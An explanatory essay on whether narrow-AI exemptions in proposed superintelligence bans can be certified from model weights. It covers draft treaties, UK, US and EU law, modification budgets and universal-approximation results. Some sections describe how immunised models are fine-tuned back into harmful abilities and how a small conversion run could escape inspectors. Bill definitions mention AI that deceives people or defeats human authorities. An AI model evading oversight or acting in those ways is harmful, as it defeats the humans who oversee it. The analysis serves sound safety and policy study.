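# Whether narrowness can be a certifiable property of model weights

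## Narrow-AI exemptions and what a certificate would have to say

Narrow artificial intelligence is AI built for a single task or field, such as predicting protein shapes or steering a car. General AI works across many fields, and superintelligence would outperform people in nearly all of them. Researchers, campaigners and a few legislators have proposed laws and treaties to prohibit superintelligence. They usually want to exempt narrow AI, since much of what people hope AI will do in medicine or transport may not require anything broader. Such an exemption would require somebody to examine a system and certify that it is narrow and will stay narrow.

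It is not obvious what a certifier should examine. A modern AI system is built around a trained neural network, which is stored as a large file of numbers. A certificate might apply to that file, or only to the working service around it, including the software, the operator and the rules on who may use or alter it. The choice matters because people copy model files, retrain them and put them to uses their developers never planned.

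### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The input, such as a photograph or a sentence, first becomes a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sums and passes the result to the next layer. In symbols, a layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W and b hold the weights, and f can be as simple as "replace every negative number with zero". The lists between input and output are the network's representations, or internal encodings, of the input. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect. For a given architecture, the weights determine the output for each input.

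Training sets a model's weights automatically. It starts from random values, runs the network on an example and measures the error. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce that error. The training program changes each weight w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η a small step size, and moves on to the next example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as hundreds of billions to trillions of weights whose deeper workings are effectively opaque. Researchers can sometimes tie a feature inside the network to particular inputs or outputs, but they cannot say with any certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training. The file a certifier would inspect contains these numbers and no list of the model's abilities.

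Training usually happens in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, which determines most of what a network can do. A language model in pretraining learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. A protein model can learn in much the same way from sequences of amino acids. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained network, usually on far less data. A developer might fine-tune a general language model on some thousands of radiology questions with good answers, until it behaves like a radiology assistant. This takes much less training than starting from random weights, because the pretrained weights already encode most of what the model needs.

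Running a model, unlike training it, leaves its weights unchanged. A draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on this distinction. Its *Article II* defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters (its weights and similar numbers), and puts prompting in a separate category. Even with the weights unchanged, though, programmers can surround a model with scaffolding (software such as search tools, a memory or a loop that calls the model repeatedly), and the combination can often do things that a single call to the model cannot. Programmers can therefore broaden a system by altering either the weights or what surrounds them.

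Four cases show that models can be narrow for different reasons. A protein model is narrow because it was trained only on protein sequences. A driving model is narrow because it outputs only controls such as steering and braking, although its cameras record everything that happens on a street. A broad language model fine-tuned to answer only radiology questions was pretrained on nearly every subject, and only a small final stage of training restricts its answers. An untrained network with random weights is harmless today because it can't do anything, but every general model starts as such a network.

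### How three proposals treat narrow AI

The most explicit exemption is in the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They want to halt progress toward superintelligence while letting people keep the AI applications they already have. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the agreement, mainly by limiting the size of training runs, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training above 10^24 FLOP, the draft's "Strict Threshold", would be illegal. Developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but would not need approval for smaller runs.

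An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so 10^24 FLOP would take one chip about 32 years, or a thousand chips at half their peak speed a little over three weeks. Scher and colleagues estimate that well-known models of 2025 already exceed that, with DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at roughly 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. They also expect better algorithms and data to make models at the same scale more capable, potentially much more.

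Compute is a poor way to separate narrow models from general ones because it measures how much arithmetic went into a network, not how broad the network's abilities are. A very large driving model would exceed the limit, while a small general-purpose model would fall under it. The treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It* addresses the first problem through carve-outs. Article IV allows the treaty's agency, the ISIA, to authorise them for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Each carve-out needs a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, and the agency's Director-General must deem the activity safe in the form proposed. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so both would initially have to vote in favour. A carve-out can permit training above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight, or create a presumption of approval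 for runs in the monitored band.

The treaty does not specify how the Director-General would reach that judgement. The carve-out clause lists fields of use, which describe a developer's plans rather than the weights that the training run produces. A car company permitted to train at 10^25 FLOP would own a network on a scale that the treaty otherwise forbids, though separate rules on post-training and pre-approved changes would restrict what the company could do next.

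The draft does give a certifier evidence to examine. Before a run in the monitored band, the developer must hand over all the training code and an estimate of the total compute, and give inspectors supervised access to the data. The agency can then demand the final model and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Under Article II, the parties are also to assume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence.

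The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Britain on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill and had already published its May draft as the *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill defines its target by capability, as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat "relevant human authorities". Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes this definition from the introduced version, and it matches the draft almost letter for letter. In the draft, those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

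The May draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has no exemption for narrow AI as such. A narrow system of any size falls outside the central definition if it lacks the power described there. A person charged with intentionally developing superintelligence could not argue in defence that the work was meant to bring some benefit or was incidental to other research. A medical purpose, which might qualify for an exemption under the MIRI text, would therefore be no defence.

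Narrow systems become relevant again through what the draft calls precursor skills, of which there are four: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. An AI system has a precursor skill only if it can do one of these things "independently", with no meaningful human direction over the material steps. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions that developers must take against material improvements in these skills. Developers would also have to identify and manage abilities that are harmless in themselves but "reasonably liable to produce transferable gains" in a precursor skill, through "shared techniques, knowledge representations, or underlying competencies".

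That wording, from the May draft, raises the main difficulty with any exemption for narrow AI. Skill at writing ordinary software seems likely to carry over to something on the list, since much of it is also useful for breaking into computers. It is much less clear whether skill at reading X-rays or modelling proteins does. ControlAI's text would require a minister to take a public position on such questions in a statement to Parliament. The statement would have to set out the threats, the evidence that the precautions are adequate, and the reasons for thinking that they restrict no more than the threats require. The minister would have to review it at least every six months.

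The bill is unlikely to get that far. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, on the day the bill was introduced, that the government would not support it, although ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

Fifteen days later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, which defines what it bans partly by breadth. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the permanent ban covers systems that outdo people at most kinds of cognitive work, as well as any system that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The bill would also pause development of "advanced" systems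 until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. The sponsors' summary defines these as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times MIRI's Strict Threshold. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would both fall below the 10^25 cutoff.

A protein model does not outperform people in most domains, and the pause would not apply to it either if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. This fits what Casar told reporters, that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

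Another provision could make even a narrow system illegal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, quotes its list of six "precursor" characteristics, any one of which would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call also mentions the capacity to deceive humans and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A protein model that helped someone design a pathogen would presumably show the weapons trait even if it were useless at everything else, so proving that it was narrow would not be enough to make it legal.

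*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early September summary of the bill, bears even more directly on certification. It defined superintelligence as a system that exhibits broad human-level capabilities or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. The shorter definition that the sponsors gave out on 23 September, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers only an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. If the law counts only present performance, the radiology assistant made from a broad language model is probably legal. If it also counts what an easy modification would bring out, the assistant may not be, because a competent engineer might be able to restore the general model in an afternoon. Whether that is possible depends on facts about the weights that no one can determine from the service's behaviour.

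The American bill has no better prospects than the British one for now. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) says it is still in committee. Even so, anyone who writes a similar law will face the drafting problem.

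### The four parts of a certificate

A court could argue for years over the word "easily," so a narrowness certificate would have to replace it with something definite. In such a certificate, an authority states that a named object lacks ability outside a named domain, under stated conditions and on stated evidence. Each of those elements can go wrong separately, and a certificate that omits one of them means little.

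A certificate would first have to identify the object it covers. "The driving model" is too vague, because a company may have dozens of versions. A cryptographic hash can identify a weights file. It is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and in practice it changes if even one weight changes. A service running in a hospital has no such fingerprint, so the certificate has to describe the software, the people in charge and the rules they follow.

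A certificate of narrowness would have to define the boundaries of the model's domain and what counts as lacking an ability outside it. Radiology questions, for example, are written in ordinary language and involve anatomy, some physics and some arithmetic, so a model that can answer them has at least a little ability in all of these. The certificate would need to set a limit on how much is acceptable. It would also need to specify whether "lacks" refers to what the model was made for, what it does when asked, or what someone could get it to do with effort, because these are different properties that require different tests.

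The certificate's conditions state a modification budget, which covers the kinds of change the certificate takes into account and the most data, compute and skill that a person making them may use. The untrained random network passes with a budget of zero, since it can do nothing, but fails with an unlimited budget, because enough training could turn a suitable random network into a general model. Neither result is much use to a regulator, so a workable budget lies somewhere in between, for instance "fine-tuning with up to 10^20 FLOP and a hundred thousand examples", and somebody has to justify the figures. The conditions might also name who may hold the object and how long the certificate lasts.

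Evidence can come from training records, tests of the finished model, or mathematical proof, but it has to fit the rest of the certificate. A thousand failed attempts to get chemistry answers out of the radiology assistant are good evidence about the assistant as it stands, but poor evidence about the same weights after a day of fine-tuning on chemistry. If the budget allows that fine-tuning, the certifier has to try it or find other grounds for the claim.

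### Two candidate objects

A certificate could attach to a model or to a system, and the EU's AI Act already distinguishes the two and places very different duties on their providers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act treats a model, at its core a set of weights, as a component, and a system as a particular setup that puts the model to some use. LawAI calls the distinction somewhat artificial and traces it to how the Act was written. Legislators first wrote rules for systems with a specific intended purpose, then added a section on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

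The superintelligence proposals also apply both to model weights and to training runs or AI systems. MIRI's limits apply to training runs, and the agency may demand the resulting weights. The British draft is mostly about "AI systems", and its inspectors could demand access to a system's interfaces and tools. After a conviction, though, a court would have to order the forfeiture of model weights and any copy or derivative of them.

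The two certificates for the radiology assistant might read as follows. In both, "deployed system" means the weights together with the software, tools, interface, access rules and operator through which people use them. A "permitted modification" is a change the certificate allows in advance, without a new examination.

| Part | Certificate for the weights file | Certificate for the deployed system |
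|---|---|---|
| Object | One file, identified by its hash | The file plus the hospital software, the interface, the access rules and a named operator |
| Claim | These weights provide no useful ability outside radiology | This service provides its users with no useful ability outside radiology |
| Conditions | Anyone may hold the file and change it within the stated modification budget | The operator keeps the weights from users and makes only permitted modifications |
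| Evidence | Training records, tests before and after attempts at retraining, and proofs where they exist | Tests through the interface, audits of the access controls, and logs of every change |

The certificate for the weights file gives the stronger guarantee, because it has to hold even for a stranger with a copy and a rented computer. It doesn't cover what the hospital's other software might add. The certificate for the deployed system can take that software into account, but it relies on the operator to keep the conditions true. If a thief copies the weights out of the hospital, the copy still has the certified hash, so the file's guarantee still applies within its budget, but the certificate for the hospital's service doesn't cover the copy.

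## Four meanings of "narrow"

Both sample certificates for the radiology assistant depend on the phrase "no useful ability outside radiology", which people can accept while disagreeing about what it means. An engineer may take it to mean that the model learned only from radiology material. A tester may take it to mean that the model did badly on every other kind of question in the test. A mathematician might want a proof that no input brings out any other ability, and a treaty inspector will mostly want to know what a stranger could modify the model to do.

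"Narrow" can describe a model's training data, its tested behaviour, its behaviour on every possible input, or its behaviour after modification. A certificate for a weights file needs the last meaning, because people can copy the file and retrain it. A model can be narrow in any of the other ways and still be easy to make broad.

### Narrow in training data

A model is narrow in its training data if all of that data belongs to one domain. If the training records are accurate, an inspector can check this without running the model. A protein model trained only on amino-acid sequences is narrow in this sense, but the radiology assistant is not, because its pretraining covered nearly every subject.

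Narrow data can still teach skills that apply elsewhere. Evo 2 is a family of models, the largest with 40 billion parameters, trained mainly to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave it puzzles unrelated to biology. They wrote 100 rules, each turning one string of eight bits into another, for instance by reversing it or flipping some of the bits. They then represented zero and one with randomly chosen DNA letters. Each prompt contained some worked examples of a rule and a new string to apply it to.

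With a single example, Evo 2 did worse than always guessing the most common answer. Each doubling of the number of examples then raised its accuracy by roughly the same amount. The Qwen3 language models showed the same pattern on the same puzzles written in digits. Evo 2 was best at copying and at local changes, while the language models did better on rules that depend on one particular bit or on a summary of the whole string.

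Eight-bit puzzles are much simpler than writing software, and Evo 2 can't read a question in English. But it produced this result without any change to its weights, and an inspector who had read only the training records would have had no reason to expect it.

### Narrow in tested behaviour

A model is narrow in its tested behaviour if it performs badly on every task testers try outside its domain. The radiology assistant could pass such a test after modest fine-tuning, and most buyers would be content with that.

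Passing is weak evidence of how a model will behave after a small change to its weights. Some researchers have deliberately made models narrow in this sense through non-transferable learning, in which extra training ruins a model's performance in a chosen domain while preserving it in the original one. Such a model would pass if tested right after this training, but Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *SOPHON* that fine-tuning it on only a few samples from the chosen domain makes it perform well there again.

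### Narrow on every possible input

Testers can try only some inputs, so a proof that covers all of them would be better evidence. For some networks the proof is easy. For example, suppose the final layer of a general language model computes f(Wx + b). If W and b are all zeros, the layer returns f(0) whatever x is, so the network gives the same output for every input. Anyone can confirm this by reading the weight file.

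The earlier layers, which hold most of what the model learned, are still intact. An engineer could add a new final layer, train only that layer on ordinary text, and expect to recover much of the general model with little compute. Developers often begin fine-tuning in a similar way, by copying everything except the last layer or the last few. Deng and colleagues note that the new model inherits more knowledge when developers copy more layers.

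A hospital might take the less drastic step of fitting a final layer that can only choose from a list of twenty X-ray findings. That network can't write a computer virus, whatever the input, because it can't produce text. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that a model that outputs a single bit might be unable to show logical reasoning except on multiple-choice questions. That exception matters for the hospital because a determined user might find a way to read yes-or-no answers from the list of findings. In any case, replacing the final layer again removes the restriction.

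### Narrow under modification

The definition that a weights certificate needs has four terms besides the weights themselves. Weights w are narrow for a domain D, relative to a set of modifications M, a budget B and a threshold t, if no change in M costing at most B raises performance on any task outside D above t. In symbols:

P(m(w), k) ≤ t, for every m in M with cost(m) ≤ B and every task k outside D.

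Here m(w) denotes the weights after the change m, and P(m(w), k) is how well a model with those weights performs task k, on a scale from 0 to 1.

D is the list of tasks the model is allowed to do well. For the radiology assistant, it would have to include some anatomy and ordinary English. The threshold t is how much ability the certifier will tolerate on other tasks. It could be the score of a random guesser or an untrained person. Breadth comes in degrees, and the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale of generality by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The certifier can specify the degree by choosing D and t.

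M lists the kinds of change that count, such as fine-tuning all the weights, replacing the last layer or merging the model with another. A certificate that lists only the kind of fine-tuning its developers tested can be true but nearly useless. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined four methods of "immunisation", which alters a model before release so that others can't easily fine-tune it for a particular harmful purpose. They varied the attacker's data, fine-tuning strategy and starting weights one at a time. Protection dropped substantially, and in many cases the immunised model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as an untreated one.

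B is the most that someone changing the model may spend on compute, data and skilled labour. Without a figure for B, a certifier can't tell a model that resists change from one that changes slowly. BECON, the method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, so whether a model treated with BECON passes depends on how long the certifier trains it.

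*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) gives the closest published definition. It sets a threshold for harmfulness and measures an attacker's resources in training steps. A model has "strong" resistance if it never passes the threshold, however many steps the attacker takes, and "weak" resistance if passing it takes more steps than the attacker can run. The paper also requires a defence built from one set of harmful examples to work against examples outside that set.

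A narrowness certificate has to cover more than this. Rosati and colleagues start from harms that the defender has identified, whereas the definition of narrowness covers every task outside D, including tasks that nobody has thought of. A certifier can test resistance to fine-tuning on, say, fraud or toxic text, but can't test every task other than radiology. The certifier would need either a convincing sample of outside tasks or an argument about the weights that holds for all of them.

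When B is zero, the only modification allowed is to change nothing, so m(w) = w. The definition then requires only that the unmodified model score no higher than t outside D, which is narrowness in tested behaviour, limited to what the tests cover. Deng and colleagues make the same point about their own framework, in which poor performance before fine-tuning is the special case where fine-tuning does nothing.

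Making no change to the weights fits within any budget, so a model that is already broad fails at every budget. If bit-string puzzles count as a task outside genomics and t is low enough, Evo 2 fails without any change to its weights. The model trained with non-transferable learning and the zeroed network fail at small budgets, because a few samples undo the first and the second needs only a new final layer.

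With no limit on B, the claim becomes empty for the opposite reason. If M includes ordinary training, the holder of the file can overwrite every weight and train a general model in the same architecture. No network large enough to hold a general model can then pass, whatever its developers trained it on, so a verdict of "not narrow" would reflect only the size of the file.

### The scratch baseline

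A certifier needs a principled way to choose B, and the obvious candidate is the scratch baseline S, the cost of training a general model from random weights. Let C be the cost of converting the narrow model into an equally able general model. If C is at least as large as S, stealing the narrow weights gives no head start to someone who wants a general model, and guarding them adds no protection beyond what controls on training would provide.

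Deng and colleagues built their method, SOPHON, around this comparison. They aimed to make fine-tuning for a forbidden purpose cost at least as much as training from scratch. They reasoned that an attacker never has to spend more than that, because the attacker can always discard the weights and start again. The cost of getting a general model is therefore the smaller of C and S. No certificate for a large enough network can hold at a budget of S or more, whatever its design, and S falls whenever better algorithms make training cheaper.

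Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, give a calculable version of the baseline, at least for simple linear models. Their attacker freezes the pretrained network and trains a small classifier on the features it produces. The difficulty of that training depends on a condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the error. In their setting, each step of gradient descent multiplies a bound on the squared distance to the best solution by 1 − 1/κ. Shrinking the bound tenfold takes about 22 steps when κ = 10 and about 2,300 when κ = 1,000.

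They call a model immunised if κ for the harmful task is much larger with the network's features than with the raw input, so that an attacker would do better to ignore the network. They also require that other tasks become no harder. But if the main directions of variation in the harmful data line up perfectly with those in the pretraining data, no choice of features can make one task hard and keep the other easy. This suggests that some pairs of abilities can't be separated in the weights, though the analysis covers only linear models.

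Measuring a head start also requires care about which compute to count. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) first trained language models on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple local rules. This helped the models learn language later, more than an initial stage of web text did. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with cellular automata, nested brackets, a synthetic retrieval task and computer code. When total compute was fixed and included the first stage, adding that stage never beat using all the compute on text.

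That comparison helps a developer decide how to spend money. A certifier is assessing a file that already exists, so only the further cost matters. Stern and colleagues also made this second comparison, for automata and brackets, by adding the first stage on top of a fixed amount of text. The first stage gave a head start with 50 million or 100 million tokens (word fragments) of text, but the advantage had disappeared by a billion. A billion tokens is a small amount by the standards of language models, so these particular weights would save someone building a capable one very little.

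The scratch-baseline argument assumes that an attacker could always train a general model from scratch, but MIRI's draft treaty would make that illegal above 10^24 FLOP. This objection has little force if C really is as large as S, because a conversion is also a training run under the treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It*, so a rule that blocks one route would block the other.

The objection has force when C is only slightly smaller than S. Suppose training a general model takes 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and converting a driving model takes 9 × 10^23. Starting from the driving model saves less than a fifth of the compute, but under MIRI's compute limits, taken alone, training from scratch is illegal, while a developer may apply for approval to do the conversion. Similarly, a group with plenty of chips but no large collection of text might be unable to train from scratch, yet able to convert a model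 if the conversion needs a hundredth of the data. A certificate would therefore have to show that C is no smaller than S for each resource separately.

Rosati and colleagues assume an attacker who can't afford to train a language model from scratch, and they leave richer attackers to controls on computing power. That division is sensible, but it means that weights matter most for the people who can't afford the baseline.

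It may also be much easier to hide a conversion than a full training run. A conversion that takes 10^20 FLOP would occupy one H100 at half its peak speed for a little over two days, and an inspector would probably not notice one chip. Training at 10^24 FLOP would need a thousand of them for more than three weeks. Secrecy depends on the absolute size of C, so a certificate that reported only the ratio of C to S would omit the figure an inspector most needs. At a ratio of one half, a conversion would still need hundreds of chips for weeks if the full run took 10^24 FLOP, but it would be easy to hide if the full run took 10^21 FLOP, as would the full run itself.

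So the argument is sound when converting the model takes at least as much of every resource as training a new one, but unreliable when it takes only "about as much". It also assumes that nobody can download a suitable general model for free. If they can, a thief has no reason to steal the driving model, however few resources the conversion takes.

### The four test cases

The table applies the four meanings to the test cases. For the last column, suppose that M is fine-tuning with or without a new final layer, B is far below the scratch baseline, and t is set at the level of a useful general assistant.

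| Test case | Training data | Tested behaviour | Every possible input | Under modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model | Narrow | Narrow on ordinary tests | Unproven | Probably narrow as regards language, on evidence from small models |
| Driving model | Partly narrow: one task, but footage of everything on a street | Narrow | Narrow for any task that steering and braking signals can't express | Unknown |
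| Radiology assistant | Broad | Narrow, if the fine-tuning worked | Unproven and doubtful | Almost certainly broad |
| Untrained random network | Narrow, because there is no data | Narrow, because it can do nothing | Narrow in practice, because it returns noise | Narrow at any budget below the scratch baseline, by definition |

The entry for the protein model rests mainly on an experiment by Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*. They trained small GPT-2-type models on protein sequences, music, artificial grammars or cellular automata, and then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. Protein training improved text prediction modestly but consistently, about as much as training on random numbers did. Training first on English Wikipedia helped far more than either, and the protein-trained weights had to change as much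 to learn language as untrained weights did.

On that evidence, a protein model is about as good a starting point for language as a random network. But Veitsman and colleagues used one small architecture and a simple encoding with one token per amino acid. Models trained first on their best non-language data also did much better, needing only about 60% of the usual number of tokens to reach the same prediction error. Evo 2's skill at bit puzzles is another reason not to assume that the result holds for the largest biological models. The experiment also tested only language, so it doesn't rule out a large head start in other non-protein domains, such as chemistry.

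The driving model's limited output makes it easy to prove what it can't do, but the proof applies only until someone replaces the output layer. Its camera-processing layers have probably learned to recognise people, signs and buildings, which could be useful for surveillance. It is much less clear whether those layers would help build a general assistant.

Of the four models, only the random network has a good result in every column, and it has no commercial value. The radiology assistant clearly counts as narrow only in its tested behaviour, which is what its customers see. An exemption based on product testing would therefore cover the radiology assistant, even though it is the easiest of the four to broaden.

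### Official and research measures of generality

The EU's AI Act has to draw a similar line by defining generality, because it places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models". Article 3(63) defines these as models that have "significant generality", can do many different kinds of task well, and are suitable for building into many other systems. Under Recital 97, the definition should be based on a model's functional characteristics, which makes it a definition of behaviour. The way a provider puts the model on the market makes no difference, so selling a broad model only to hospitals would not make it narrow. Use matters mainly in an exception for models that developers use for research or prototyping before release.

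The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose that amount of compute because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. It chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy. Whether a model falls within the definition depends on whether it is significantly general, even if the test gives a different result.

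Most of the guidelines' examples of models that are too narrow to count involve 10^24 FLOP, ten times the indicative level. They include models trained specifically to:

- transcribe speech, or generate speech from text
- sharpen images or fill in missing parts of them
- play chess or video games
- model weather patterns or physical systems
- generate music or sound effects

The chess and weather models do not meet the rule of thumb because they produce no language, images or video from text. The speech transcriber meets it because it generates text, and is an exception only if transcription is all it can currently do competently. A transcriber trained on that scale may well have learned a good deal about language in order to tell apart words that sound alike, but the guidelines include no test of how much fine-tuning it would take to make it answer questions.

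The European Commission looks beyond a model's present behaviour in one respect. It treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run through any later development by the same provider. If a company pretrains a broad language model and then fine-tunes it for radiology, the result counts as the same model and presumably keeps its general-purpose status. (Different rules apply when another company does the fine-tuning.) This same-provider rule is the closest the guidelines come to a test of the weights, although it relies on the weights' history rather than on measuring them.

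*On the Measure of a Model* (2025), by Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, takes a more direct approach and defines generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks. It adds a second measure based on how success falls off with difficulty. This plots a model's success rate ψ(h) against difficulty h and takes one divided by the spread of the curve as generality. It is meant to reward a model that succeeds reliably up to some level and then fails. Used without the average, though, it would lead a regulator to rate weak models as more general than strong ones. A model that always succeeds up to difficulty 1 and never beyond it scores about 3.5, while one that always succeeds up to difficulty 4 scores about 0.43.

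In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Burden and colleagues designed a more practical measure for the EU definition. They test four broad kinds of ability: attention and search, understanding and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Each test question is rated for how much of each ability it demands. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, excluding questions that are harder in some other respect. The scores are then either averaged or compared one by one with a pass mark.

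Which models are included depends heavily on the cut-off. Given the average scores that Burden and colleagues report, a cut-off of 4.0 would exclude OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.90, but include a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, at 4.13. They do not recommend a final cut-off.

Their procedure also excludes, before any testing, models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. That is reasonable for the AI Act, where what matters is what a model can do for its users. But if a narrowness certificate used the same rule, difficult cases such as the driving model would pass without anyone examining what their inner layers could support. The measure also describes behaviour, which can depend on more than the weights. Burden and colleagues note that web search, a calculator or a better interface can extend what a model can do, and they want evaluators to specify in advance which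 of these it may use. The same weights can therefore get different generality scores depending on the software around them.

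## Universality: the argument that any network could be made general

Since people can alter any weights file they hold, someone might conclude that no network deserves a narrowness certificate. The argument runs like this:

1. Anyone who holds a weights file can change the numbers in it.
2. In a large enough network, some setting of the weights computes any given function, including whatever function a general AI computes.
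3. Small changes to the weights, or a well-chosen input and no change to the weights at all, already reach a very wide range of functions.
4. Therefore every network is potentially general.

The premise that people can edit weight files is undisputed. The claims about what networks can compute are supported by theorems and experiments, but most of these results hold only under conditions on size that are missing from the conclusion.

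### Some setting of the weights computes any function

Mathematicians call a family of networks a universal approximator if, for every function f in some class and every error ε > 0, the family contains a network h that stays within ε of f on every input in a bounded region. Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, traces the classic results to Cybenko and to Hornik and colleagues, who both published in 1989. The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of N neurons:

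h(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x − b₁) + … + c_Nσ(w_N·x − b_N)

Here σ is a fixed function, such as an S-shaped curve, and the other letters are weights. Such networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if N is large enough. It is easy to see why with a single input number. A steep S-curve is nearly a step, and a step up followed by a step down makes a narrow block. Blocks of the right heights, placed side by side, can follow any continuous curve like the bars of a chart. Narrower blocks follow the curve more closely but require more neurons.

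Leshno and colleagues proved in 1993 that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, given enough neurons, if and only if its activation function σ is not a polynomial. If σ is a cubic, for instance, the network's output h is at most a cubic however many neurons it has, so it can't closely match a more complicated curve.

The bigger restriction is that the network must be "large enough". In the standard bounds that Petrov surveys, the number of neurons N grows like (1/ε)^d for a function of d input numbers, where ε is the error. With ten inputs, halving the error multiplies the bound by about a thousand, and with a hundred inputs by about 10^30. Deeper networks and better-behaved functions can need far fewer neurons. But the theorem is about a family of networks with no limit on size, so it doesn't establish that the one fixed-size file a certifier examines has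 room for a general model.

Universal approximation also guarantees only that a good setting of the weights exists, regardless of their current values. An engineer could reach such a setting by overwriting the radiology assistant's weights with those of a published general model, but this would use nothing from the original file.

### Small changes with a large reach

The argument would be much stronger if a small change to the existing weights were enough. Some of the best evidence comes from the normalisation layers in many image networks. These layers bring each internal feature to a standard range, multiply it by one trainable number, γ, and add another, β. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze all the other weights at their random starting values and trained only γ and β.

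Their 110-layer network had 1.7 million parameters, of which they trained about 8,300. It classified 69.5% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 93.3% when they trained everything and 10% for guessing. An 866-layer network reached 82%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a 200-layer network included the right answer in its top five guesses 32% of the time. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet. Training the γ values worked better partly because it pushed between a quarter and a half of them close to zero, which switched off random features that were no use.

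That is impressive for untrained weights but still well short of an ordinary image classifier. Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, proved a stronger result that allows the random network to be much larger than the target. For any target network with l layers of width d, a random network with 2l layers, in which every other layer has width d², can with probability 1 reproduce the target exactly when only γ and β are tuned.

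Suppose the target has ten layers of width 1,000, or about 10 million weights. The random network then needs about 20 billion weights, and the engineer sets about 20 million values of γ and β. That is a thousandth of the number of weights in the random network, but twice the number in the target.

The same arithmetic applies to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lightweight and very common form of fine-tuning. Instead of changing a D × D weight matrix freely, the engineer adds the product of a D × R matrix and an R × D matrix, where R is called the rank. A small R means training only 2DR new numbers instead of D². *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) proved that, under mild conditions, LoRA can turn a frozen, fully connected network of width D into any shallower target network of the same width, provided the rank is at least D times the target's depth divided by the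 frozen network's depth. For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, a rank of half the embedding size (the length of the vector that represents each token) is enough to reach any target of the same size.

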